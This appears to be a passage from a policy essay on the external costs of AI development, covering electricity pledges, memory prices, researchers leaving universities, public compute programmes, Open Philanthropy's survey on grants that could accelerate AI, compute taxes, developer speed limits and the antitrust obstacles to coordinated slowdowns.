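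Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* reports that the pledge has no binding enforcement and that the White House mentioned no audits or penalties. When the utility Duke Energy joined in July, North Carolina's attorney general asked it to put the promise in a formal agreement with state regulators, according to WHQR's *Attorney General calls on Duke Energy to commit to data center protections* (2026). Duke says data centres will cover their costs even without such an agreement.

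Some states have gone further. Virginia requires customers that need 25 megawatts or more to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution they contract for, and 60% of the generation, whether they use it or not. Their contracts must last at least 14 years. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the costs that data centres shift to other customers. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

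### Why nobody pays for memory or lost researchers

The reasoning behind Anthropic's electricity promise would also apply to memory chips, because in both cases new demand raises prices for other people. The main difference is probably that people who pay for electricity can stop a data centre, while phone buyers in other countries have no say in whether it gets planning permission. According to Klaus and MacCarthy, local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 projects in 2025, with planned investment of $156 billion.

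Electricity regulators already divide costs among customers, but memory reaches phones through a global market of chipmakers, phone makers and shops, where no authority decides which buyers bear the price rise.

Compensation could be expensive too. Suppose AI demand caused all of the extra $240 billion that buyers will pay for memory in 2026, and buyers outside AI pay half of it. If Anthropic compensated them in proportion to its 7 or 8% of the world's AI compute, it would owe about $9 billion a year. The increase that Anthropic itself caused is probably smaller, because other AI companies would have bought much of the same memory if it hadn't.

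Cost is a weaker excuse for developers not to offset the losses from hiring researchers. In the earlier example, 100 hires cost people outside AI $3.75 million a year, or $37,500 per hire. With the higher estimate for scientists, the loss was about $110,000 per hire, which is still small next to the pay of the people developers compete hardest for. But those figures are rough, and a physics department has no way to bill a developer for its loss. The researchers also chose to leave, so a developer may not feel that it has taken anything.

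### Computing power and money for universities

Developers and governments give universities some help, though not as compensation for these effects. In March 2025 OpenAI announced NextGenAI, a programme with $50 million in grants, computing funds and access to its models for 15 research institutions. The United States has run a pilot of its National AI Research Resource since January 2024, giving researchers time on public and donated computers. A government task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100.

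| Public or university resource | How long a developer takes to use as much |
|---|---|
| NextGenAI, if the institutions spent all $50 million on H100s at $2.35 an hour | about 12 hours for OpenAI |
| A full year of Isambard-AI | about 28 hours for OpenAI |
| The $2.6 billion proposal for the US resource | about 24 days for Anthropic |

The OpenAI rows are based on its estimated 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The Anthropic row is based on its spending of nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

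Universities can do useful research without matching developers' computing power, but these programmes are far too small to let many groups train large models, and credits for using a company's model don't let researchers look inside it. During a shortage, a new public supercomputer also takes most of its chips from other buyers. A developer can avoid this problem by lending some of its own chips. One per cent of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025 would have equalled that of about two Isambard-AI supercomputers.

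Joint appointments let a researcher keep teaching while working for a developer. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto for ten years. It is unclear how much teaching these appointments preserve. Gofman and Jin counted partial and full departures together, so their study doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Research grants can pay for doctoral students, who are easier to add than experienced professors. When universities are short of funded places, a grant may keep someone in research who would otherwise have left. But a grant for AI research may draw in a student who would have studied physics, and an AI developer may later hire that student.

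### How one funder weighed acceleration

Funders of safety research face a similar choice, because their grants can speed up AI too. In 2023 Open Philanthropy planned to pay for better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. Ajeya Cotra, who led the plan, expected the results to bring powerful AI closer by attracting investment and helping developers improve their models. Cotra thought the benefits outweighed this effect, because people would understand how fast AI was advancing and could base precautions on what it could do.

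To guard against the unilateralist's curse, Cotra first asked 47 senior people who worked full-time on AI risk whether the programme would do more good than harm, leaving aside whether the money could be better spent elsewhere. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative, and Open Philanthropy went ahead with the programme.

Of the 30 respondents, 11 said their first instinct was that they were torn, so the group was less comfortable than the totals suggest. One person who leaned positive objected to funding a $5 million training run but thought that projects under about $1 million were probably good. That condition is more useful to a funder than a simple yes because it identifies the kind of grant most likely to speed up AI.

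A commenter argued that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra chose the 47 people, opened the request with "I want to launch", and could see who had answered. She also had influence over funding in the field, so people who hoped for a grant had a reason to be polite.

The people surveyed all worked on AI risk and might share the same mistakes. This matters more than the missing replies, because 25 of the 47 people would have supported the plan even if all 17 who didn't answer had opposed it. Respondents also gave only an overall verdict and weren't asked how many days of acceleration they expected, so the survey couldn't show whether they agreed about the size of the harm.

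### What governments could require

#### A tax on computing

A government could tax accelerators or their use. The displacement formula suggests that this would do little to slow AI during a shortage. When factories are full (s = 0.1 and d = 0.5), a 10% tax on all buyers would raise the price they pay by 1.7% and reduce output by 0.8%. Chipmakers would absorb most of the tax because they would rather accept a lower price than leave their factories idle. When suppliers have years to adjust (s = 2 and d = 1), the same tax would reduce output by 6.7%.

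The revenue could still pay for public research. If Anthropic kept spending at its third-quarter rate, a levy of just over 1% on its computing costs would raise as much each year as the US task force proposed to spend. The main objection is that developers could move their data centres to countries without the tax. A broad tax would also raise costs for hospitals and universities unless the government exempted them.

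#### Reserved supply

Governments could instead require chip sellers or cloud companies to set aside part of their supply for public research. One per cent of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 would be 160,000, almost thirty times as many as Isambard-AI has.

Reserving chips for some buyers doesn't increase the supply, so if large developers have already signed binding contracts, start-ups and small cloud providers may get fewer. Officials would also have to decide who deserves access. In 2025 US senators proposed a related rule that would have given American buyers priority over customers in China. Nvidia opposed it, saying it would restrict competition to solve a problem that didn't exist.

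#### Speed limits

In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a rough research note for the think tank Forethought, Davidson (2025) proposes that each developer work out how fast it can safely improve its models and promise not to go faster. The limit would be a rule in the developer's own safety policy, though a government could make it compulsory.

The limit is one of several protections in the proposal. Developers would pause if AI appeared to have doubled the pace of software progress compared with 2020 to 2023, unless they had strong security, outside oversight and other safeguards. One test is whether three years of progress at the old pace takes 18 months or less. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic may already be moving at that speed.

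Davidson would let a developer exceed its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception makes the promise easier to accept but much weaker, because every developer can look for a rival that seems less careful. The developer could also adopt a new policy with a higher limit. A speed limit wouldn't by itself free chips for other buyers, since the developer could use its chips to serve more customers.

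### Why developers can't easily agree to slow down

An agreement among all the leading developers would avoid the need for such an exception and could remove the harm that none of them can prevent alone. But US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to produce less, even if they believe the public would benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' society, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

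In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Each company is normally free to slow down on its own, and public statements alone don't prove an agreement. But the risk of a lawsuit gives executives a reason to avoid even discussing a slowdown.

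Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both may be right, depending on what the companies discuss. They can probably share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour with little legal risk, but a promise to delay the next model is much closer to an ordinary restriction of output.

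A waiver could also protect agreements that serve the companies more than the public. Leading developers might agree to keep prices high or shut out a newcomer and call the agreement a safety measure. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust law also limits how developers can respond to competition for researchers. In 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple and other technology companies that had agreed not to approach each other's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by employees. An agreement to stop bidding up researchers' pay would face similar objections, because the companies would save money at the researchers' expense.

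Developers can more safely lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since US courts generally protect joint petitions to the government. Another safer option is for each developer to publish what it would do if its rivals took certain precautions, as Anthropic has done. This requires no secret talks, but it works only if other companies make compatible promises and outsiders can check whether they keep them.
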